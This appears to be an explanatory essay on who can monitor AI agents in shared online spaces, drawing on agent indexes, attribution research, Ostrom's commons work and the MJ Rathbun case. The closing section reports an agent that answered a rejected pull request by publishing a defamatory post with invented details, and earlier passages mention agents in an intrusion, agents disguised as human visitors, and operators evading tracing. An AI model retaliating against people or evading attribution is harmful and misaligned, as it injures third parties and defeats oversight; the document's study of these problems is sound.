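# Who monitors AI agents in shared environments, and how

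## Which parties can see an AI agent at work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or online services, over many steps, with little human direction. Agents now change code in public repositories, edit reference works, post in forums, and shop and book on commercial websites. These are shared environments, meaning that several parties use them and none of the agents owns them. Monitoring means observing conduct to detect a breach of the rules, trace it to someone and respond. People have always monitored one another, and much of the practice carries over to AI agents. The main difficulty is that the evidence about any one action is scattered among companies and people who mostly have no dealings with each other.

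In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a tour company instructs an agent to keep the opening hours of forty museums correct on a volunteer-written online travel guide that anyone can edit. The agent runs on a language model that the company rents from an AI firm. Each night, the agent checks the guide against the museums' own web pages and changes the entries that differ. One night it misreads a city's holiday notice and marks eleven museums as permanently closed.

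| Party | What it can see of that night | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the tour company, which set the agent running and can switch it off | Its own instructions, the agent's report, and a step-by-step record if the product keeps one | Most of what readers and editors of the guide make of the changes |
| Model provider: the AI firm that serves the model | The text that enters and leaves the model, with a customer account attached | The guide itself, and any software the operator runs around the model |
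| Host: the organisation that runs the guide | Page requests, eleven edits, an account name, a network address | The instructions, the model and usually the operator |
| Intermediary: a company that carries or filters the guide's traffic | The same requests, alongside traffic to its other customers | The purpose of the visit |
| Other users | The edits, and anything the account writes on discussion pages | Nearly everything else |
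| Regulators and researchers | What companies give them and what they can collect from public pages | Private records, unless they have a legal power to demand them |

In principle, the operator has the fullest view. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed trace, and twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached the usage limit. The researchers read public documentation and did not test the products, so an undocumented feature would be recorded as missing. An operator with a good trace may also choose not to read it. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who set up AI companions that can act online, several participants limited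 their own oversight as a form of respect. One built an email channel partly so that she would not have to read her agent's letters. Another rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, but stepped in as soon as it disclosed her occupation in a public forum.

A model provider may see a great deal of text without recognising the task an agent is carrying out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this limit in its research on agents. Through its API, the interface by which other companies' software calls the models, it can observe agents at thousands of customers, but it analyses each tool call in isolation and cannot reconstruct how the calls form longer sequences. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, it can link requests across sessions. The limit comes partly from the research method, because Anthropic chose not to guess how customers had built their agents. Staff who investigate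 a single account might well piece together more. In the museum case, though, the AI firm would still hold forty small, unremarkable comparisons of opening hours.

A host first has to work out whether an agent is there at all. Maynard's *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* uses the term "silent agent" for automation that works through an ordinary browser or a customer's session without an identity the site can verify. When a person and an agent share one logged-in session, the host has only behavioural and technical clues to tell them apart. A strict filter turns away agents that customers sent, and a loose one admits malicious automation. Maynard works for Akamai, an intermediary that sells such filtering, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

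Intermediaries can at least compare activity across sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports counts by the security company Cequence across the businesses it protects. Among established agents, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying, managing an account or paying rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% in November, which a single shop could not have known from its own traffic.

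Researchers depend heavily on what companies share. Anthropic has published findings from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, using a method that protects users' privacy. Outsiders can see the totals but not the sessions. When Staufer and colleagues invited developers to correct their entries in the Index, 23% responded, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### Detection, attribution and response

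Monitoring has three steps, and different parties often carry them out. Detection is noticing that something has gone wrong. Attribution is linking the act to a particular agent and to the operator or model provider behind it. Response is stopping the conduct, repairing the damage or imposing a penalty. In the museum case, a volunteer who lives near one of the museums may detect the error but cannot attribute it. The host can undo the edits and block the account, but only the tour company or the AI firm can stop the agent.

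Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the break between detection and attribution the "observability gap". Someone who encounters an agent can watch and interact with it, but cannot see its model calls or the account that pays for them. The model provider can see both, but not the outside events that led to the calls. In one of their examples, a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service. That company can see all the offending traffic but cannot link it to the account behind it.

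Similarly, in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalies in the evaluation that had produced it. The attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected, because the traffic included no standard way for Hugging Face to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

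Human attackers leave the same gap, as Chocron and colleagues concede, and investigators can close it in individual cases with platform records, payment trails and legal process. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and the researchers worry that agents can generate incidents faster than people can work through them. To speed this up, they propose that an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, for example an unusual product name on a web page. The body notes when the agent read the page, then sends the text and a narrow time window to the model provider, which searches its logs for a match and finds the account. In the researchers' tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. For operators who rewrite incoming text to remove such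 markers, the researchers put the signal into the meaning of content that the agent needs for its task, so that removing it also spoils the agent's work.

The method works only if the provider keeps logs and cooperates, and if someone can place text where the agent will read it during a known period. It would miss an agent that made eleven edits and never returned.

Public documents cover monitoring far more often than ways to stop, reverse or challenge an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for controls that a reader could clearly find. Monitoring traces were clear in 37 documents. The point at which a person or a rule could halt the agent was clear in six, recovery from a wrong action in two, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in one. Researchers have little reason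 to discuss complaints procedures in their papers, which may explain some of the imbalance, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. But the finding is consistent with a situation the paper describes, in which the operator has a complete technical trace while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. A museum that loses a weekend's visitors because of an agent's action would be in that position.

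Even the operator's ability to stop an agent varies. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. Four products that ran autonomously had none, and some business platforms only let operators stop every agent at once.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

The usual division of the technical measures comes from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024). *Visibility into AI Agents* defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses three ways to get more of it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper deals mainly with agents that a company runs as a service, or whose underlying model it serves, because that company already handles the inputs and outputs and could apply all three measures. It does not call for immediate adoption, and much of it discusses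 the measures' possible downsides.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's actions that shows others an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. It can be a line in the header of a web request or a watermark on an image. The company that runs the agent attaches it, and hosts, banks or other agents can read it. Its designers must decide which actions carry the mark, who may see it and whether it points to one particular agent. A fuller version comes with an "agent card", which can list test results for the underlying system, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible. A regulator that receives complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. More detailed cards can reduce users' privacy, because a user's name and goals reveal a lot about them,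 while the fact that an agent is involved reveals very little.

Real-time monitoring is automated inspection that flags or blocks problems as they happen. Providers can inspect everything that passes through the model, and hosts can inspect what reaches them. Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a bar on leaking sensitive data. A provider could also hold a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as banks do. None of this requires storing the activity. Chan and colleagues compare a filter that immediately deletes a harmful message with an archive of everyone's chats, and note that some cloud companies had already promised certain customers not to log their use while still screening it for abuse.

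Software can only flag what it can recognise at that moment. A filter might catch eleven museum closures in a night but would probably let a single closure through. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats this difficulty as a principal-agent problem, the economic term for problems that arise when people delegate work to someone whose conduct they cannot fully observe. Monitoring is a standard remedy for such problems, but Kolt doubts that it will work as well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Providers try to compensate with layers of monitoring, though people still have to sort the alerts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers as fast filters, slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic review of stored logs.

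An activity log is a record of an agent's inputs and actions, from which investigators can reconstruct events. They can learn more about the agent's overall behaviour from the provider's log and more about its effect on the site from the host's. Logs need to be kept for a long time to reveal harms that emerge slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias might become apparent only across many decisions, by which time the agent may no longer be running. Of the three measures, activity logs intrude most on privacy because they remain after the agent has served the user's purpose.

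All three raise a larger worry. If agents take over people's shopping, correspondence and paperwork, a record of what agents do becomes a record of what their users do, and it is easy to collect because it passes through a few companies. Chan and colleagues would limit access in two ways: by detail (totals, records without names, or named records) and by quantity (every record, approved searches only, or single records for a stated reason). Removing names gives limited protection, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data anonymized in this way. Chocron and colleagues propose a fairly narrow form of access, a search limited to one piece of text and a short window. *A Life of Its Own* makes a further distinction that seems sensible for shared environments: users may leave an agent's private writings unread, but actions that affect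 others, such as public posts, messages to third parties and purchases, should stay open to inspection and correction.

At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a site could check, and one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. Six used browser-like names and household or local network addresses, which made their traffic resemble a person's. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor, a legitimate agent and a scraper apart. That looks about right, except for the seven agents with published details.

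On 13 November 2026, Sierra and Meta released a protocol for agents to identify themselves when they arrive at a company's site, according to Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*, a vendor's blog post. Meta's Muse agent, which Maynard had listed among those that don't identify themselves, now checks for that protocol first on every site it visits. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* links to official address lists for several OpenAI and Anthropic services, but notes that Claude Code requests from users' own devices remain unverified. Whether a site can verify a company's agent can therefore depend on where the agent runs.

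A name that nobody can verify may mislead, because any bot can copy it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in Cequence's data, 63% of visits made under the name of Perplexity's agents were probing for secrets such as keys and configuration files. Cequence cautioned that this did not show Perplexity was behind the probing.

### Open models and divided work

A model provider can contribute to monitoring only if the agent calls a model that the provider serves. If the tour company ran an open model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, no provider would see the inputs and outputs, and only the company would hold the full record. The guide would have its server logs but nothing to match them against. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents outside the scope of their method. If the operator instead rents an open model from a hosting company, the calls again appear in a company's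 logs under an account.

An operator can also divide the work, with one provider's model planning the task and another's writing the edits. Each provider then sees only a fragment, which may look too minor to justify any monitoring. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could do this deliberately. It also happens for ordinary business reasons. Nine of the 30 products in the Index let customers choose among model providers, which businesses like because they can avoid depending on one supplier.

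Nearly all agents in the Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and Chocron and colleagues point out that even malicious operators tend to use hosted models because these are the most capable and the easiest to set up. This suggests that providers could still see most capable agents, at least in part. The argument weakens as downloadable models improve, and it offers hosts little reassurance because even a modest model can damage a travel guide.

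Chan and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the missing provider. Companies that rent out computing power could look for large deployments and ask for proof of monitoring, and hosts could refuse service to agents without identifiers. But a handful of companies supply most rented computing, so watching their customers would come close to watching much of society. If hosts admitted only agents from certified providers, users would have to accept whatever logging those providers chose. Neither measure would reliably catch a single agent working through an ordinary browser on a desktop computer.

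### Formal and informal monitoring

In formal monitoring, a rule assigns someone the job. A site may require approval before an agent edits, a statute may require logs, and an inspector may have the right to read them. Informal monitoring is done by people who haven't been assigned to it, such as a volunteer who notices odd prose, a victim who reads server logs, or a journalist who asks a company whether an account belongs to it.

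Informal monitoring matters because, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, no single party sees every sign of harm. Some harms are spread so thinly that developers and operators may be unable to detect them, and these come to light only when affected people report them to the company, the police or the press. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database then gather the cases from news reports and public submissions. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. That figure concerns faults in commercial services, so it is only indirect evidence about agents on other people's websites. But those services had automated monitors, and a volunteer-run site with fewer tools presumably relies on people more.

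A human reader can monitor an agent without an identifier or help from the model provider, and she can judge meaning. A volunteer checking a shared guide, for example, knows that a museum is open because she walked past it. But she sees only the agent's public conduct, often after the damage is done, and can rarely tell who sent it. She is also unpaid and probably checks the guide because she uses it or helped write it, which gives her a stake in it that the agent lacks.

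## Why a stake in a shared place makes monitoring work

People who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal have long watched one another, largely because they depend on the place. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) found communities that had run shared resources for centuries with their own rules, monitors and fines. Many economists had expected people to ruin such resources unless a government or a private owner took charge.

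These human commons are a useful but imperfect baseline for AI agents. Ostrom studied resources such as water and fish, where whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. An online travel guide isn't used up by being read, but careless agents can use up the limited time of the volunteers who check it.

### Monitoring on an irrigation canal

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals in Valencia, Spain, met at a monastery to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, which officials to elect and what fines to charge. Farmers in the area were still meeting to revise their rules about 550 years later, when Ostrom wrote.

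In most seasons water is scarce, and it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. When it reaches a farmer, he may take as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he doesn't open his gate in time, he has to wait for the next round. He cannot know exactly when his turn will come, so he tends the fields near the canal as his turn approaches. From there he can easily see whether the farmer before him is taking too much, and that farmer can see whether he opens his gate early. Monitoring takes no extra work, since both are at the canal to get their own water.

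The farmers also pay guards, called ditch-riders, to patrol the canals, and elect a syndic to supervise them. The syndic must farm land on the canal himself, and he can lose his post if he handles the water unfairly. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or the syndic can take it to a water court, which meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral.

Ostrom derived eight "design principles" from long-lived arrangements like this one. One is that the people who monitor the resource and its users either are users or answer to them. Accountability gives a guard a reason to do the job well, because the people who can dismiss him also suffer when he neglects it, and they are often close enough to notice. Another principle is that people who break a rule are likely to face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. A local guard can judge those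 circumstances better because he can tell a habitual thief from a neighbour trying to save a dying crop.

Castellón had a similar system, and its surviving books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, so the roughly 200 recorded thefts amounted to 0.8% of the opportunities. The guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would leave compliance at nearly 97%. The rules allowed heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. Two-thirds of those fined in a year offended only once.

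Ostrom argues that small fines were enough because most farmers were willing to keep the rules as long as the others did. She calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, who choose to pay but know that the state can force them, and who would be less willing if they thought everyone else was cheating. Catching an offender therefore warns him and reassures his neighbours that they aren't fools for complying. A harsh fine on a usually honest farmer in a desperate season might only make him resent the system.

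Monitors who know the community can adjust to its circumstances. During the depression of the 1930s, inspectors in the Japanese village of Yamanaka kept quiet about widespread illegal woodcutting because they were confident it was temporary and would not really harm the forest. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes was so strong, even for the guards, that all the adult men patrolled together every night.

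All the long-lived communities that Ostrom examined put effort into monitoring and sanctions, which she takes as evidence that reputation and shared norms were not enough on their own. But we cannot tell from her cases how much the monitoring contributed, because the same communities also had clear boundaries, suitable rules and ways to settle disputes.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Experiments can separate these influences. The title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) alludes to Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements are only words unless someone can enforce them. The study compared groups that could talk, groups that could penalise one another, and groups that could talk once and then penalise one another repeatedly.

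Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the design and gives results from this line of experiments. Eight people each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round. They can put them into a private option with a fixed return or into a shared pool, which pays less per token once the group puts in too many. The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool. If each person simply makes the best choice given what the others do, everyone puts in eight, and the total of 64 yields only 39% of the best joint result. Participants receive real money, usually $15 to $25 for a session. The groups with 25 tokens, which had more scope to overuse the pool, produced these results:

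| What the group could do | Average yield, as a share of the best possible | After subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | No fines |
| Talk once | 55% | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | No fines |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt a system of fines | 93% | 90% |

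Participants paid a fee each time they fined someone. When they couldn't talk, they fined too much, apparently sometimes to get back at people they suspected of fining them. The penalties reduced overuse but left the group worse off than with no penalties. When participants could talk, they were able to agree on what counted as a breach, and groups that had voted for fines broke their agreements only 4% of the time. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking also worked better than penalties in later experiments by researchers including Ostrom, in which participants harvested tokens in a computerised environment.

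The 90% figure probably makes voting look slightly more effective than it was, since groups willing to adopt fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experiments also made monitoring unrealistically easy. Whenever fines were available, the software showed everyone, at no cost, what each participant had contributed, identified by computer number, so nobody had to look for a breach or work out who was responsible. The results show how well penalties can work among people who stay in the same place and can tell who did what, even without knowing names. They give little indication of what it would take to create those conditions on an open website.

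### When a penalty deters

A simple calculation helps to explain why staying in the same place matters. Suppose that an actor weighs what it would gain by breaking a rule against what it could expect to lose. It complies when

p(F + V) > g

where p is the chance that someone catches and identifies it, F is the fine, V is the value of its future access to the place, and g is the gain from the breach. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on V.

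| Actor | p | F | V | Expected loss | g | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular user who needs the place | 0.2 | 20 | 100 | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| Visitor who doesn't need it | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 10 | No |
| The same visitor under closer watch | 0.6 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Owner of a disposable account worth 1 | Up to 1 | Uncollectable | Replaceable | At most 1 | 10 | No |

The fine alone outweighs the visitor's gain only if p exceeds 0.5. No amount of monitoring deters the owner of the disposable account, because even if the host catches the account every time, its owner abandons it, loses 1 and keeps 10.

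The chance p depends on both detection and attribution. If a host notices 80% of breaches but can link only a quarter of those to someone, p is 0.2. Hiring more people to look for bad edits can raise p to 0.25 at most, even if they catch every breach. Better attribution could raise it to as much as 0.8.

In Castellón the fine was trivial, so the risk to future water access was presumably the main deterrent. The formula simplifies this, because a farmer who stole once did not lose his water for good. For him, V would be the part of his access and reputation that he put at risk. The formula also leaves out shame and the wish to keep a promise, which must partly explain what happened in the groups that could talk but not impose fines.

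The gain can also come from skipping a precaution rather than from a deliberate offence. The tour company in the museum example wanted correct opening hours and gained nothing from marking eleven museums as closed, but it saved money by letting the agent edit without a human check. A penalty meant to prevent such accidents has to outweigh that saving.

### Why newcomers pay for disposable identities

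A disposable identity is an account or name that its owner can easily drop and replace. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that such identities also make life worse for people who never misuse them. The paper mentions a woman who invented illnesses and other troubles to win sympathy in an online support group for eating disorders. After the group expelled her, she went on to deceive other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse.

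In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to every name. If names are permanent, the community can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can replace their names freely, a cheater takes a new one and is welcomed as a newcomer.

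Established members of a community can treat newcomers badly some of the time, and newcomers can put up with it until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues." It makes a good name worth keeping, because a person who abandons it has to go through that treatment again. This is sturdier than threatening to stop all cooperation after any breach. That threat deters everybody in theory, but one slip or one malicious player then ends cooperation for everyone.

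Honest newcomers are penalized too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. If a share α of the members leaves each round and new members replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α). If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better. Newcomers bear this loss. When people traded cards for the game Magic, for example, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

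Agents could raise these dues. If operators can give an agent a new account whenever a host blocks the old one, the host has a reason to hold every new account's edits for approval. A museum curator who wants to correct one entry would then have to wait for approval too.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but it works badly when people differ in wealth. A fee high enough to deter a rich offender keeps poorer people out. A website would have the same problem if it charged a hobbyist with one agent as much as a company with thousands. Friedman and Resnick also consider a bond that the owner forfeits for bad conduct, but this requires a central authority that everyone trusts to judge that conduct.

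They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the new name without seeing it, so it knows that the applicant has a name but not which one. They compare the cryptography to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Other members can judge the name by its record without learning who is behind it.

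Accountability therefore does not require real names. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that it usually fails online because identities are disposable, though people blame anonymity. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona. Moore (2018) similarly distinguishes a durable identity, which stays stable within a setting, from a real name. For agents, the durable identity would have to belong to the operator or be traceable to it. If each agent had only its own permanent name, an operator could still get a new name by starting another agent.

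### Three meanings of "no stake"

People who say that an agent has no stake in a shared place may mean that sanctions don't hurt the agent, that its operator doesn't need the place, or that nobody can be held responsible because nobody knows who sent the agent. Each claim can be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

Suppose first that a sanction doesn't hurt the agent. A blocked agent has no crop to lose and may not even remember the block. The host can still protect itself by making the harmful action impossible or harder to complete. It can limit how many entries an account may change in a night, hold large changes for approval, or give new accounts access only to a test copy. These measures reduce g, since an agent that cannot publish eleven closures gains nothing by attempting them. They also protect against agents' honest mistakes, but legitimate users face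 the same limits and delays.

If the operator doesn't depend on the place, losing access won't trouble it either. A company that copies the guide once and never returns has a V of zero. Liability can replace the missing stake by making the operator pay for the damage, which raises F. It also gives the operator a reason to supervise the agent, because checking the edits may be cheaper than paying for the errors. But liability works only if a court or regulator can reach the operator and the operator has enough money to pay. A student who leaves an agent running on a rented server may be unable to pay and barely aware of the damage.

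Identification is the remedy when nobody knows whose agent it is. The identifiers and log searches proposed by Chan et al. and Chocron et al. would raise p, and a durable identity would stop an operator from limiting its loss by abandoning an account. Identification can be enough by itself if the operator already cares about the place. For example, the tour company might send its customers to the travel guide and want to stay on good terms with the volunteers, in which case a message to the right person could end the problem quickly. A known operator that doesn't care about the place will ignore the message unless the host can also block it or claim damages.

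### Rules that agents follow without a threat

One objection is that agents may not need deterrence. A farmer leaves his neighbour's water alone partly because he fears the consequences, but a model provider can train an agent to respect other people's rules, and an operator can instruct it to. If that works, it matters little that the agent has nothing to lose.

The objection is right that an agent without a stake may still follow rules. The experiments with talking alone suggest that people, too, follow rules for reasons other than fear. But an operator that profits from ignoring a host's rules can leave them out of its instructions or tell the agent to disregard them. Whether the agent follows the host's rules then depends on its training and on whether the provider expected the situation. The intrusion into Hugging Face came from agents under test at a leading AI company, so hosts cannot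 take good training for granted.

To find out how much deterrence matters, researchers could give the same agent the same task and rule, and vary only what they tell it about monitoring and penalties. If its compliance didn't change, it would more likely be due to training or instructions than to deterrence. If the agent behaved better when told that someone was watching, monitoring would have some effect even on an agent with nothing to lose, perhaps because it had learned from human text how people behave when watched. Researchers have begun to test language-model agents in games with a shared resource.

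The test should also make the rule inconvenient. If an agent avoids overusing a resource when it doesn't need more, that reveals little about what it will do when following the rule would keep it from getting the result its operator wants. Long tasks would show whether the agent still follows an instruction it received hours earlier. Some rules should appear only on the host's own pages, because that is where an agent in a shared environment would find them. Hosts' records of real breaches would also help, although they cover only the agents that hosts recognise.

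Monitors would still have work to do even if agents almost always followed the rules. An agent that takes 10,000 actions and breaks a rule once in every 1,000 will commit about ten breaches a night. Deterrence can't prevent a breach caused by misreading a holiday notice, so monitoring is useful in such cases mainly for finding and repairing faults, as with any other machine.

### Who pays for monitoring

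Someone has to do this work, and the person who does it rarely receives most of the benefit. Suppose that checking one night's edits takes a volunteer an hour that she values at 10, and that a corrected entry is worth 0.5 to each of 200 readers. The readers together gain 100, so the check is well worth making, but the volunteer's own share is only 0.5. Each volunteer would therefore rather someone else did it. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Ostrom quotes, similarly says that the punisher nearly always gives something up, while the benefits of punishment spread across the whole group.

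Ostrom's communities got round this by making monitoring easy or by rewarding it. The waiting farmer watches with no extra effort. In Castellón, whoever brought a successful accusation kept a third of the fine, and in some Japanese villages the detectives kept the sake that offenders paid. Monitors also gained status and learned whether their neighbours were complying, which helped them decide whether to keep complying themselves. In a mathematical model by Weissing and Ostrom, which Ostrom summarises, monitoring likewise keeps theft down only if the reward for discovering a thief makes up for the effort of looking.

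Most of these rewards are weaker in a place that agents visit. Each new farmer on a canal also watches it, because he is waiting for the same water. An agent that edits a guide adds entries to check and normally checks nobody else's. It can also make changes far faster than a volunteer can verify them, so each edit adds to her work but barely to the operator's. The status she gains by catching mistakes may not make this work worthwhile for long, particularly if the same mistakes return under another account.

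A host could pay staff to monitor agents or charge operators for the checks. Operators would then pay for the work their agents create, as the farmers of Valencia pay their own ditch-riders. But charging operators would also give the host a reason to find too many faults. In Castellón the syndic received two-thirds of each fine and still kept fines to pennies, perhaps because he answered to the farmers who paid them. The people who run a travel guide don't answer to operators, although operators can take their agents elsewhere if the charges are too high.

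## Open-source maintainers and the MJ Rathbun agent

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read and reuse, and most let strangers propose changes. On GitHub, a website that hosts many of them, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Many maintainers are volunteers who, like the people who check the travel guide, are short of time. In February 2026, one maintainer found that turning an agent away could also cause problems.

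### The refusal and the attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case, he describes a surge of poor contributions written with AI. In response, matplotlib had begun to require any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

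An account called crabby-rathbun then opened a pull request offering a small speed improvement. It belonged to an agent that used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. The agent was easy to detect because it identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noticed that its profile had a row of the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw.

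Shambaugh closed the request. The project kept the task for beginners, and he had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change. The task was meant to teach people who might stay with the project, and Shambaugh thought that was wasted on a short-lived agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to merge from anyone.

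The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in the pull request discussion. In the post, it blamed the refusal on insecurity and prejudice and used Shambaugh's own contributions to portray him as a hypocrite. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, but the post stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

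About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He spent hours that day writing a reply. Shambaugh considers himself an unusually well-prepared target because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. A less prepared volunteer might merge a doubtful change or give up reviewing to avoid the same treatment.

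The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but its article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written and that the reporter had generated with AI. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as reputation working as it should, because readers knew whom to blame and the site risked losing their trust. The agent's operator was unknown, so nobody could put the same pressure on them.

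### What each party could see

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says they told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and keep a blog, so that they could read about its work there instead of receiving messages.

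The operator's replies were five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

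The operator monitored the agent mostly by reading what it published, which could reveal a harmful post only after it was public. Holding posts about named people for approval would have taken little effort and could have stopped this one.

The operator also switched among models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. It is unclear from Shambaugh's summary whether the operator intended this. The company whose model wrote the attack probably still received much of the relevant text, because writing it required the agent's instructions and some record of the refusal. But the company may not have known that the agent was about to publish the attack.

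GitHub had the widest view of the agent's public conduct. It hosted the pull request and the comments, and the blog had a GitHub address. It presumably also held sign-in records, whereas everyone else could see only the account's public actions.

Shambaugh argues that no central party can shut such agents down, because they run on people's own computers and use a mix of commercial and open models. That is true of the software, but GitHub could have suspended the account, and a model provider could have cut off the customer running the agent if it had known who that was. In the end, Shambaugh asked the operator to stop the agent and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account was inactive by the time he published the operator's statement.

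The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

### Why the evidence cannot settle who was responsible

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

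The timing of the account's activity is one piece of evidence that no one was operating it by hand. Using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected the account's public actions and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that stretch. A person could hardly have kept this up, particularly while also researching and writing posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession.

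But an operator can send an instruction in seconds and leave the agent to carry on. An agent ordered to attack would show much the same 59 hours of activity as one given no such order, so the timing does little to support Shambaugh's estimate that autonomy was nearly four times as likely as direction. The timing is mainly evidence against a human doing everything.

The writing style makes it likely that a model wrote the attack but, like the evidence above, doesn't show whether anyone asked for it. The agent's posts had many features typical of AI-written text, whereas the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. The statement also had curly apostrophes, which suggest a word processor, while the agent's posts had straight ones.

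OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain-English configuration file that both the operator and the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also instructed the agent not to be an asshole, and nothing in it called for an attack on anyone. The file makes it easier to believe that the attack was unprompted. The operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared, so the agent may have added them itself.

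However, the file comes from the operator, who had a reason to play down their involvement. The agent published a copy that matches except for the last several lines, which are missing, but the operator controlled the agent too. The agent also commented that corrective guidance had come only after the attack. In the same comment, the agent claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

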